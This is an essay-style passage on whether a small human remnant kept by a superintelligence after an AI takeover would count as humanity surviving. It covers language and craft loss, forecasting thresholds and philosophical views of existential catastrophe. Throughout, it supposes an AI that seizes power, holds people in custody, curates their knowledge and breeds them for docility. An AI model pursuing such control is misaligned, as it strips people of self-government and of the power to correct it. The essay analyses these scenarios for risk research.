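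Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse. In response, *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a player alone would have had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads at the end. If players in groups did no better or worse, the chance that nobody made nets would be 64% in a group of 2, 41% in a group of 4, 17% in a group of 8 and 3% in a group of 16. The observed figures were 53%, 42%, 17% and 8%. So group size made little difference to what each player could do, but larger groups were much more likely to include somebody who still had the skill. The effect is modest, and groups of up to 16 can't show whether it continues from 5,000 people to 5 million.

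Other experiments have had mixed results. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles in ten chains, and those who could look at three earlier attempts did better than those who saw only one. Experiments with paper planes and folk tales found no such benefit. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a 2025 study, notes that music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and that how people are connected may matter more than how many there are. For a remnant, that favours several villages in occasional contact, each able to try different things, over one crowd where everybody copies the same person.

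### Languages

Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, counts 7,170 living languages in its 2026 edition. Roughly half have fewer than 10,000 speakers, and only about one person in a thousand speaks one of these small languages natively.

Languages can last with very few speakers, as they did in Aboriginal Australian groups averaging about 500 people. The Hutterites still use their own dialect of German after about 150 years among English speakers. Small languages usually die because parents stop passing them on. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) classifies 44% of languages as endangered, meaning their speakers have begun teaching their children a more dominant one.

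If 500 speakers living together are enough to keep a language alive, a remnant of 5,000 people could keep ten languages. A remnant of 5 million could keep all of today's languages, since 500 speakers of each would come to about 3.6 million people. But this would take thousands of separate villages and a keeper that chose people by the language they speak.

Survivors chosen at random would do much worse. Two random people have about a 3% chance of sharing a native language. Among 5,000 random survivors, about 600 would be native speakers of Mandarin, while a language with 1 million speakers today would have, on average, less than one. Roughly a fifth of the survivors could speak some English, so the group would probably use English as its common language, and their children would grow up speaking it or some mixture. The descendants of the *Bounty* mutineers and their Polynesian companions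 on Pitcairn still speak a mixture of English and Tahitian. A random group of 5 million would include at least 100 speakers each of perhaps a thousand languages, but scattered speakers rarely pass a language on.

### Jobs, sciences and crafts

A group can know far more than any one member because people can divide knowledge among themselves. Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, simulated 300 people in 15 groups of 20 who combined tools to invent better ones. When people could share inventions but remember only eight tools each, they specialised in different lines of tools and came to depend on one another. Some of these populations reached the model's twelfth stage of technology, compared with the eighth when everyone had unlimited memory. Even small hunter-gatherer societies in Central Africa have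 elephant hunters, song composers and healers who treat only babies.

A few hundred people are enough for some division of labour, but a modern economy divides work much further. The official American classification lists 867 detailed occupations. The table scales today's numbers down to the size of a remnant.

| | 5,000 people | 5 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, if half of people work | 2,500 | 2.5 million |
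| Workers per occupation, if spread evenly over 867 | 3 | 2,900 |
| Researchers, at today's world average | 6 | 6,000 |
| Researchers, at the rate of the most research-intensive countries | 40 | 40,000 |
| Neurosurgeons, at the American rate | None | 90 |

Academic databases sort research into about 250 fields. A remnant of 5 million could have 24 researchers in each at the world average, or 160 at the higher rate. Those are small numbers, but probably enough to teach the next generation what is already known. A remnant of 5,000 could have a few people each in perhaps ten fields. These estimates only scale with population, and a keeper could move people from factory work into science.

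Suppose a remnant of 5,000 people has 2,500 adults, none of whom needs to earn a living, and each takes up one craft. By Henrich's formula, the more crafts they divide themselves among, the simpler each has to be, because fewer people practice it.

| Number of crafts | Learners in each | Hardest craft that lasts (α/β) | Learners who beat their teacher at that craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 8.4 | 1 in 4,450 |
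| 10 | 250 | 6.1 | 1 in 450 |
| 100 | 25 | 3.8 | 1 in 45 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.2 | 1 in 9 |

This is probably too pessimistic, because it treats a full-time craftsperson like somebody who makes a net now and then. Vaesen and colleagues point out that skill depends heavily on practice, so a group can make up for having fewer gifted learners by training longer. People whose food came from a keeper would have more time to practise than almost anyone in history. But a craft with five practitioners could end with one bad accident, like the lifeboat disaster in which 15 men of Tristan da Cunha drowned.

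Industry is harder to scale down, and estimates of the population it needs vary widely. Elon Musk has said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million people, while the novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining the technology of the time would take at least 100 million. Neither estimate is sound, because neither rests on a detailed count of the jobs involved. Real countries don't show the minimum either, because they all trade. Iceland is rich with about 400,000 people, but it buys its aircraft and computer chips abroad. Britain had steam engines and cotton mills in 1801 with a little over 10 million people, but it imported all its cotton. With the raw materials, a remnant of 5 million might manage something like early industrial technology, but one of 5,000 could not. A kept group would need its own industry only if its keeper stopped supplying goods.

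### Records and living teachers

In Henrich's model, skills decay because errors add up. Each generation copies the best living person, who may be less skilled than the best of the generation before. If learners could always go back to a perfect recording of the original master, their skill would settle at a fixed distance below the master's, even in a tiny group. Frozen sperm from the founders does much the same for genes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), which applies Henrich's model to AI systems trained on AI output, compares fresh data to migrants joining a population. Old recordings could serve the same purpose for a remnant.

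This works only if people can learn from records as well as they learn from each other, and often they can't. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built one, and none managed it from published papers alone. Good video and a machine tutor would be much better than a journal article, but nobody has yet taught a whole culture that way.

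Conservationists have tried to preserve the song culture of a small population of birds. *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) describes the regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird with perhaps fewer than 250 adults left. Young males learn their songs from older ones. Zoos founded their population with nestlings, which had no adults to learn from, so the young males copied one another and sang like babbling juveniles. Since 2020 keepers have played young males recordings of wild males and housed them with two wild-born tutors. By 2021 the song they were teaching had disappeared from the wild, so only zoo birds now have it.

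A keeper that restarted humanity from frozen embryos would face the same problem as the zoos. Children without a shared language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when new schools brought them together from the late 1970s. The new language would be a complete human language, but it would not be any of the 7,170 living today.

Hebrew is the best example of a revived language. It stopped being anyone's everyday speech nearly 2,000 years ago, but Jews kept reading, writing and praying in it. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who moved to Jerusalem in 1881, raised a son to speak only Hebrew, and other families and schools followed. About 9 million people now speak it. The texts preserved the grammar and thousands of words, but the revivers had to coin words for modern things, and their pronunciation came from the communities they had grown up in. There were also always people who could read the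 texts aloud. A remnant that had only recordings of a language, and no one who understood them, would find it harder to revive.

A keeper could store every book ever published, but a small group couldn't read them all. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books. If everyone read 20 a year and no two people chose the same book, 5 million people would need about 16 months to read each book once. A group of 5,000 would need 1,300 years, so most books would be files that no living person had opened.

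### What the keeper would choose

A keeper's help could weaken skills as well as preserve them. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to people who learn with AI, on the assumption that AI help makes copies both more accurate and more alike. In one example, people take advice from an AI but do the work themselves, which cuts their errors by 20% and the variety of their results by 5%. The ratio of error to variety then falls from 9 to about 7.6, and the number of learners needed to maintain the skill falls from 4,550 to about 1,100.

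In their other example, the AI does most of the work and halves both error and variety. The ratio of error to variety stays at 9, so the skill still needs 4,550 learners. It would need far more if the AI reduced variety more than error. Halving error but cutting variety to a quarter would double the ratio to 18, and the skill would need about 37 million learners. All these percentages are assumptions, so the examples only illustrate the risk.

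In the simulations, people drifted towards letting the AI do the work because that gave each person better results straight away. Populations that only took the AI's advice overtook the others after 18 generations. A keeper that wanted people to stay skilled might therefore have to refuse some of their requests for help.

The keeper would also decide what people could learn. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* notes that forbidding the teaching of a people's language is a way of destroying its culture and was part of the original definition of genocide. A keeper could limit what people learned without forbidding anything, by leaving a subject out of the archive or by providing excellent tutors in music and none in weapons, computing or the history of the takeover. Adults from before the takeover would remember what was missing, but their great-grandchildren would know of it only from stories.

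The superintelligence's choice of whom to keep might matter most. If it wanted variety, it could take a few people from every culture, but there would be too few from each to form a community that kept its language or religion going. It could take specialists, but 5,000 outstanding musicians and surgeons would have little in common apart from their professions. If it wanted a group that was easy to look after, it might prefer one like the Hutterites, who already live communally, reject violence and limit their contact with outsiders. Or it could take one whole community. If it took 5,000 Faroe Islanders, Faroese and the islands' ballads and chain dances would probably survive almost intact, but most of what is particular to other cultures would survive only in the archive.

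## Whether a remnant counts as humanity surviving

If a superintelligence kept 5,000 Faroe Islanders alive and everyone else died, the human species would still exist. Forecasters who define extinction as the population falling below a certain number would mostly say that humanity had narrowly avoided it. But most philosophers who write about existential catastrophe would call this one, since they define the term roughly as the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

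### Where forecasters draw the line

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions a year or two ahead. They spent four months trying to persuade one another, with little success (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

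Besides extinction, with its threshold of 5,000 people, the participants forecast "catastrophe", in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 0.38% | 3% |

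These rules count a population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, though nothing in the genetics or the simulations changes at that size. Remnants of 5,000 or more fall between the two rows, along with events such as a pandemic that killed 900 million people and left 7 billion. We therefore can't tell from the tournament how likely forecasters thought a remnant was.

Their written reasons show that they were thinking of an AI that would overlook or ignore more than 5,000 people. One team called 5,000 "an incredibly small number of people" and pointed out that about 2 million live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. Another doubted that even an AI obsessed with making paperclips would search every small island and jungle village. A third compared remote peoples to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. These arguments don't apply to an AI that had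 everybody in its power and chose to keep 3,000.

In 2023 the institute's researchers used a much higher population threshold. They brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world population is below 1 million, or the world economy is below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years. The final medians in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) were 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

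A group held at 5,000 people would meet the definition, even if it died out partway through the million years, since zero is also below 1 million. But if the keeper let the group grow by 1% a year, it would pass 1 million after about 530 years and no longer meet the definition. Whether a group meets the definition therefore depends on whether the keeper ever lets it grow, which seems a better test than how many people are alive on a particular day.

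The economic condition works less well. A remnant of 5 million would be well above the population threshold, but to produce $1 trillion a year it would have to average $200,000 per person, more than twice what Americans produced in 2022. So a rich, comfortable remnant could count as a collapse. If the AI's own industry counted as part of the world economy, output would be enormous and the condition could be met however few people were left.

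Others draw the line elsewhere. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts humanity as having avoided extinction if a group of 5,000 lasts 300 years. Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls an event "omnicidal" if it kills all or almost all humans, which would include a takeover that spared 5,000. Levin also groups a tiny captive population with extinction. Most of these lines fall between two outcomes the philosopher Derek Parfit compared, a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone.

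### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent, drastic loss of its potential to develop well. Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) examines both definitions.

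Greaves finds that the best version of the extinction test is whether intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth dies out prematurely, not whether our species dies out. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is whether it dies out early. And if our descendants became a new species as intelligent and sentient as we are, that would be no loss in itself.

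That wording has the odd result that a sentient superintelligence built on Earth might itself qualify, in which case it could kill every human without causing extinction in this sense. Greaves accepts something close to this, holding that from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe for an AI to replace humans if the AI is also intelligent and sentient. The survival of a few thousand people would hardly affect that judgement. Anyone who thinks it should must care about humans in particular, not only about minds with the right abilities.

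"Potential" also needs a definition. It could mean the best future that is still possible, but almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is as good as it was before, yet the dictatorship is plainly an existential catastrophe. Greaves therefore prefers to ask how much the event lowers the expected value of humanity's future, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. An event is an existential catastrophe if

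E(before) − E(after) > α × (E(before) − E(extinction))

where E is expected value and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

As an illustration, suppose extinction is worth 0, the expected value of humanity's future before the takeover is 100, a remnant held forever is worth 1, and a remnant that the keeper releases recovers the full 100. With a 1% chance of release, the remnant's expected value is about 2, far below the 10 needed to avoid an existential catastrophe if α is 90%. It would need about a 9% chance of release, or nearly 50% if α is 50%. On this approach, the keeper's intentions matter much more than whether it holds 5,000 people or 50,000.

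The people in the remnant might not know those intentions. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and everyone outside its inner circle still hopes to overthrow it. The catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and people who found out later would only be learning that it had happened. Similarly, members of a remnant could spend centuries reasonably hoping for a release that their keeper had already ruled out.

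Greaves's definition is also relative to a time, and people born in a remnant would start from a much lower expected value than we do. An epidemic that killed them all would destroy all the value that was left, so it would be a second existential catastrophe. Releasing them would be what Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value by at least as much as humanity's future was already worth.

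The value of 1 for a remnant held forever is a moral judgement. *Democratising Risk* criticises a family of views that define existential catastrophe by the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future. Someone who cared more about whether people live decent lives than about how many people there are might value a well-treated remnant at 30 or 60. With α at 90%, neither outcome would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves also notes that some people reject the starting point because they don't think extinction would be very bad.

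### Types of extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, distinguishes several meanings of the term. In demographic extinction, the human population falls to zero. In phyletic extinction, humans evolve into another species, so there is no last death. Terminal extinction means that our species disappears for good, and final extinction means that it does so without leaving successors. In normative extinction, our descendants survive but have lost something essential, such as consciousness.

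The conservation category "extinct in the wild" fits a remnant of living people much better than any of these. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists a species as extinct when there is no reasonable doubt that its last member has died, and as extinct in the wild when it survives only in captivity, in cultivation or well outside its old range. A species can recover from this status, as Przewalski's horse did after conservationists returned captive animals to Mongolia.

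Under the union's guidelines, a population isn't wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive management, such as being fed. The test would also work for people, though "wild" is an awkward word for a species that lives in cities. A group in a supplied shelter would fail and a group farming its own valley would pass, regardless of how many people were in each.

### Four things that can survive apart

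Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "humanity", for things that usually go together:

- the biological species, meaning creatures that could have children with people alive today;
- the particular people who are alive when the takeover happens;
- human culture, including languages, skills, religions and memories of the past;
- the power to shape a common future, which people exercise by deciding together what happens to them.

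The table tests these on four cases, all after a takeover in which nearly everyone else has died.

| Case | Species | People alive now | Culture | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people in custody | Survives | 1 in 1.6 million | A few languages and crafts | None |
| 5 million people who govern themselves within limits | Survives | 1 in 1,600 | A large part, if the keeper chose them for it | Over local affairs only |
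| A vault of frozen embryos | Could be restored | None | Only in records | None |
| Descendants bred into something different | Depends on how different | As many as the keeper spared | Depends on what they can learn | Probably none |

A group of 5,000 people in custody could last for many thousands of years, limited only by its keeper. Its members could tell stories, raise children and argue about religion. But they couldn't decide for themselves to have more children overall, leave, or learn something the keeper had left out of the archive. The keeper might grant any of these requests, but they couldn't force it to.

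A self-governing group of 5 million could hold elections, change its laws and punish its own criminals, and it would be a thousand times larger than the tournament's line of 5,000. The superintelligence would probably limit the group's territory, population and any research into AI. The Sentinelese, who may number fewer than 200, run their own affairs on an island in the Bay of Bengal that India claims and closes to outsiders. Their freedom lasts only as long as the Indian government wants to protect it. A self-governing remnant would depend on its keeper in the same way, but no other government or public opinion would restrain the keeper.

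Conservationists don't usually call a species alive because its cells are in a freezer. The last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, died in 2000. In 2003 scientists used its stored cells to produce a clone, which lived for only a few minutes, and the ibex is still extinct. If a superintelligence kept only frozen human embryos, humans would be extinct too. If it later raised the embryos, the species would have returned after a gap. Greenblatt's rules don't clearly settle whether this would reverse the extinction. They exclude humans whom an AI creates later and who aren't really "downstream" of people living now, but an embryo conceived before the takeover does descend from such people. More importantly, only the superintelligence could decide whether to raise the embryos.

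**Descendants bred into something different.** Breeding can change behaviour long before it creates a new species. Dogs have lived apart from wolves for more than 10,000 years and can still interbreed with them. A remnant bred for docility for a thousand years would almost certainly still be *Homo sapiens*, even if few of its members could imagine refusing an order. They would count as survivors under Greaves's test as long as they were intelligent and sentient. If the keeper bred them to be much less intelligent, they could fail that test while still being biologically human.

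Greenblatt counts drastic changes made to people without their consent as death, but wouldn't call it extinction if humans knowingly chose to become very inhuman beings. Neither rule covers selective breeding, because it alters nobody who is already alive. Each child is born slightly different from its grandparents and can't consent to who its parents are. A definition of survival that covers kept populations would need to specify how much change through breeding is allowed.

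The forecasters' definitions and the philosophers' definitions disagree most about the living groups:

| Definition | 5,000 in custody | 5 million with self-government | Embryos | Bred descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every human is dead (Greenblatt) | Survival | Survival | Extinction, unless revival counts | Survival, if they are still human |
| Fewer than 5,000 people (2022 tournament) | Survival, just | Survival | Extinction | Depends on numbers |
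| Under 1 million people or $1 trillion for a million years (2023 study) | Catastrophe | Possibly a catastrophe, because of output | Catastrophe, unless revived and allowed to grow | Depends on numbers and output |
| Loss of potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Catastrophe | Probably a catastrophe | Catastrophe | Probably a catastrophe |

### The case for calling a kept group survival

The simplest argument that a remnant counts as survival is that a species is extinct only when none of its members are left. The people in a remnant would be as human as we are, and it would be strange to tell them that humanity had died out. Groups of fewer than 5,000 people have formed complete societies many times, and about 500 people founded the Māori population. If the disputed bottleneck 930,000 years ago happened, our ancestors may have numbered fewer than 5,000 for over 100,000 years. Under the tournament's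 rule, they would have been extinct that whole time, even though we are descended from them.

On this view, humanity could survive in a remnant even if the remnant had no power. Conquered and enslaved peoples have lost control of their future without ceasing to exist. For example, Poland's neighbours divided the last of it among themselves in 1795, but the Poles kept their language and religion, and they had a state again in 1918.

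The best reply is that nobody was deliberately closing off these groups' futures. The Māori had empty land, and the ancient population could grow when conditions improved. The powers that ruled Poland were human states, which lost wars and collapsed. A superintelligence that has already won might never weaken, so a captive humanity could wait far longer than Poland's 123 years and never regain its freedom. The historical cases show that a small or conquered people is still a people, but they are much weaker evidence that such a people will recover.

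### The case against

The other side holds that when we hope humanity survives, we mean more than a breeding population. We mean a civilisation of billions that makes discoveries, changes its mind and decides what to do next. If a fire destroyed a city and a museum housed one family from it in a replica of their street, few people would say the city had survived. The superintelligence would also decide how many children were born in the remnant and what they learned. On this view, the remnant resembles an exhibit about humanity, even though the people in it are real.

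A good answer to the claim that a captive remnant with no say in its future amounts to extinction is that we already have words for such a terrible loss, such as conquest, captivity and collapse. Calling it "extinction" as well hides an important difference, because living people, unlike the dead, might one day be released or might persuade their keeper to give them more room. The claim also implies that humanity was absent from many past societies, which we don't believe. Most people who have ever lived had no say in the direction of civilisation, and many lived under rulers who controlled whom they married and what they could read.

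This answer seems right about the word "extinction", but the argument against survival doesn't need that word. Its main claim holds for any remnant that will never be free. It seems clearest to say that the species has survived, that most people and most cultures have not, and that humanity no longer governs itself. By contrast, the tournament's rule would call 4,900 free people extinct and 5,100 captives survivors.

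### What a forecast of "extinction" means

Thresholds matter most when somebody compares two forecasts without checking what they are about. Take an imaginary forecaster who gives these chances for the century:

- 2% that AI kills everyone;
- 1% that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people;
- 1% that it leaves between 5,000 and 1 million;
- 1% that it leaves between 1 million and 80 million;
- 5% that more than 80 million live, but AI holds all the power for good.

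| Question | The forecaster's answer |
|---|---|
| Will every human die? | 2% |
| Will fewer than 5,000 people be left? | 3% |
| Will the population fall below 1 million for good? | 4% |
| Will at least 99% of people die? | 5% |
| Will humans permanently lose control? | 10% |

The third answer assumes that none of the small groups ever grows past 1 million. All five answers come from the same beliefs, and someone could report any of them as this person's "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), people use that term for literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and loss of control over society.

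Published forecasts also differ in which outcomes they count. Hadshar sets the tournament's 0.38% and 3% beside several older estimates. Ord's 10% is for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, which includes permanent captivity at any population size. The forecasting site Metaculus's 1.9% is for an AI failure that reduces the population by more than 95%, which could leave nearly 400 million people alive. Ord's figure is 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but an unknown part of that gap exists because his forecast covers more outcomes.

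On Metaculus, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. The forecast that the population would fall by at least 10% in some five-year period before 2100 stood at 33%. A group of 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. They therefore thought some people would probably survive for at least two decades after such a fall, but the question covers any cause, and probably few of them were considering people kept alive by a superintelligence.

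Surveys of experts tend to use broader wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the other. "Similar outcomes" could easily include a captive remnant, so these figures aren't estimates of the chance that everybody dies.

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary even more. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites one threshold of 10 million deaths and another of 10% of the world's population, which is 80 times as many. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe could mean just over 1 million deaths, which would leave more than 99.98% of people alive. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030.

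The format in which people give their estimates can affect the results more than the threshold does. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when asked for percentages. A member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised them, but thought it would be smaller among the tournament's participants because many of the specialists already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

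Thresholds don't explain most of the disagreement about AI risk, though. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, a question whose answer wouldn't change if a small remnant survived. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so changing the question reduced the ratio between the groups from about 170 to 32. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports near agreement, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, only when the period was extended to 1,000 years and the outcomes included very low well-being and a halving of the population through misalignment. Any remnant left by a misaligned AI would fall within those outcomes, whether it had 5,000 people or 5 million.

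## What a remnant's survival would be worth

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. According to The New York Review of Books, he guessed that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because killing the last 1% would also destroy all of humanity's future.

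This looks like a strong reason to value a remnant, but it depends on the survivors' descendants recovering. Suppose that without the 99% war there would have been 8 billion people for the next million years. If the descendants of the war's 80 million survivors got back to 8 billion within 1,000 years, the war would prevent at most 0.1% of the years of human life in those million years. Killing the survivors as well would prevent nearly all the rest.

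If a takeover left 5,000 people, and their keeper held them at that number for the whole million years, they would live only 1 in 1.6 million of the years of life that humanity would otherwise have had. By Parfit's reasoning, the difference between peace and this takeover would be about 1.6 million times the difference between this takeover and extinction. Almost all the loss would come from the deaths and the cap on growth, and hardly any from the remnant's eventual end.

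Beckstead, Singer and Wage apply Parfit's reasoning to the Toba eruption. They argue that if it had killed everyone, the deaths would have been trivial compared with the loss of the 100 billion people who have lived since. But if a keeper had capped the population at 5,000, fewer than 5 million people would have been born in the 74,000 years since, assuming modern lifespans of about 80 years.

### Adding up the years

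A remnant's size can also be judged by how long it would take to make up for the lives that the takeover cut short. If the 8 billion people now alive each lived for 73 years, roughly the world's average life expectancy, they would live 584 billion years in total. A steady population of 5,000 would need about 117 million years to match that, and 5 million people would need about 117,000 years. People alive today have already lived part of their 73 years, so replacing only the years they have left would take perhaps 60% as long.

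Our species is about 300,000 years old, so a population of 5 million might well last 117,000 years, but a group of 5,000 is very unlikely to last 117 million years. Mammal species typically survive for roughly a million years, and a group that small would probably need its keeper to repair or replace its genes long before then.

A small group can still add up to a lot of people if it lasts long enough. Beckstead and colleagues note that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. Over that time, a constant population of 5,000 people living 80 years each would total about 62 billion lives, around half of everyone born so far. A population of 5 million would total more than 500 times everyone born so far. But Bostrom's conservative estimate of humanity's potential is at least 10 quadrillion lives, and 62 billion is only about six millionths of that.

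These totals depend on the assumptions that a year of life in a remnant is worth as much as any other and that extra people make the world better. Many people don't think about extinction this way.

### What people think when researchers ask

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and 100% last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

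The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third was the original question with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness unless everybody died. The table gives the share in each group who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

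| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they answer unprompted. The effect of the reminder suggests that many of them hadn't been thinking about the future at all. All the increases among the British and American public were statistically significant except the American one for sterilisation, which narrowly missed significance.

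None of these people were judging a remnant that never recovers. The reminder told participants that survivors could have a long future, and the wonderful-future version told them that humanity would return to its original size. If the prompts worked because they drew attention to recovery, people should care less about saving a group that cannot recover. The zebra result is evidence against this. Hardly anybody expects zebras to build a better civilisation, yet about twice as many people thought losing the last 20% was worse than losing the first 80% for zebras as for humans. Some of them may simply have wanted the species to continue, and a remnant would satisfy that wish.

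No independent team appears to have repeated the three-outcome comparison. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) repeated only the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. In its two American surveys and one Chinese survey, 66–70% said it would be, compared with 78% of the Americans Schubert and colleagues had asked. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. A remnant would preserve some progress and have some future generations, but nearly everyone would still die.

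### Three kinds of view about extinction

Billions of people alive today will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that the main difference seems to be whether other people outlive them. Philosophers disagree about why that matters, and so about whether 5,000 survivors would be enough.

Torres applies a classification of these views to extinction by superintelligence, separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is also a loss. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be better than humanity's continued existence, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

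**Equivalence views.** Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications. On such a view, a superintelligence that spares 5,000 people does as much good as somebody who saves 5,000 people from any other disaster. That is a lot of good, but it makes the takeover only 0.00006% less deadly. It also doesn't matter whether the 5,000 can found a lasting population, so 5,000 survivors too old to have children would count for as much as a healthy breeding group with the same number of years left to live.

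Many people who hold that we should count only harm to people who exist also think that nobody loses anything by never being born. On their view, a happy remnant that lasted a million years would be no better than one whose members happily chose to have no children. But if the survivors' descendants were miserable, every generation would add new victims.

Torres adds that dying in an extinction could be worse than dying in another disaster, because the victims couldn't take comfort in the thought that it wasn't the end of the world. A remnant could give the victims that comfort, but only if they knew about it and cared whether it survived.

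**Adding up welfare.** The best-known further-loss view is total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better if the sum of everybody's welfare is higher. The person-year totals above follow this approach. On this view, a remnant of happy people would be better than nothing, but losing it would be a tiny loss compared with the takeover itself. The public seems undecided about whether extra happy people improve the world at all. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans, whose average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

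**Humanity for its own sake.** *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) argues that the reason to sustain humanity is that it has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. We can value something this way without wanting more of it. People who love the Great Sphinx want it to last, but they don't want more Sphinxes.

Frick's view is probably the most favourable to a small remnant. Frick finds humanity special for its language, reason, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and sense of history, among other things. A group of 5,000 could have all of these to some degree, so it might keep most of what Frick values with less than a millionth of the people. The keeper's choices could still ruin this. Frick thinks we have reason to want a humanity that flourishes, not one that just "grimly soldiers on". In one of Frick's examples, each generation starts from scratch and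 doesn't know that earlier ones existed. The species survives but loses much of what we mean by humanity. Children raised from frozen embryos with no access to the past would be in much the same position.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx, because a forest lasts only if new trees replace the dead ones. Valuing a forest commits people to keeping enough trees, though nobody can say exactly how many. It doesn't commit them to planting more forests. Finneron-Burns also imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. Few people who worry about extinction would feel much better on hearing that a few happy people had survived. Humanity would be over on the definition Finneron-Burns prefers, which requires human bodies along with reason, culture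 and flourishing.

Finneron-Burns's two survivors don't meet the definition because they are unlikely to flourish or to continue scientific and cultural progress. A kept group of 5,000 would be a harder case. If treated well, it could flourish and write new songs, but it probably couldn't do much new science, and its keeper would already know far more than it could discover. A self-governing population of 5 million would meet the definition much more easily. Parfit described people who care most about the highest achievements in science, the arts and moral progress, and expect those achievements to come in future centuries. For them, a remnant that could only practise old arts might be worth little more than extinction.

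**The continuation of our projects.** The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after our death. He expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* gives his conclusion that in one specific sense the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own, because without it we would find it much harder to treat other things as mattering.

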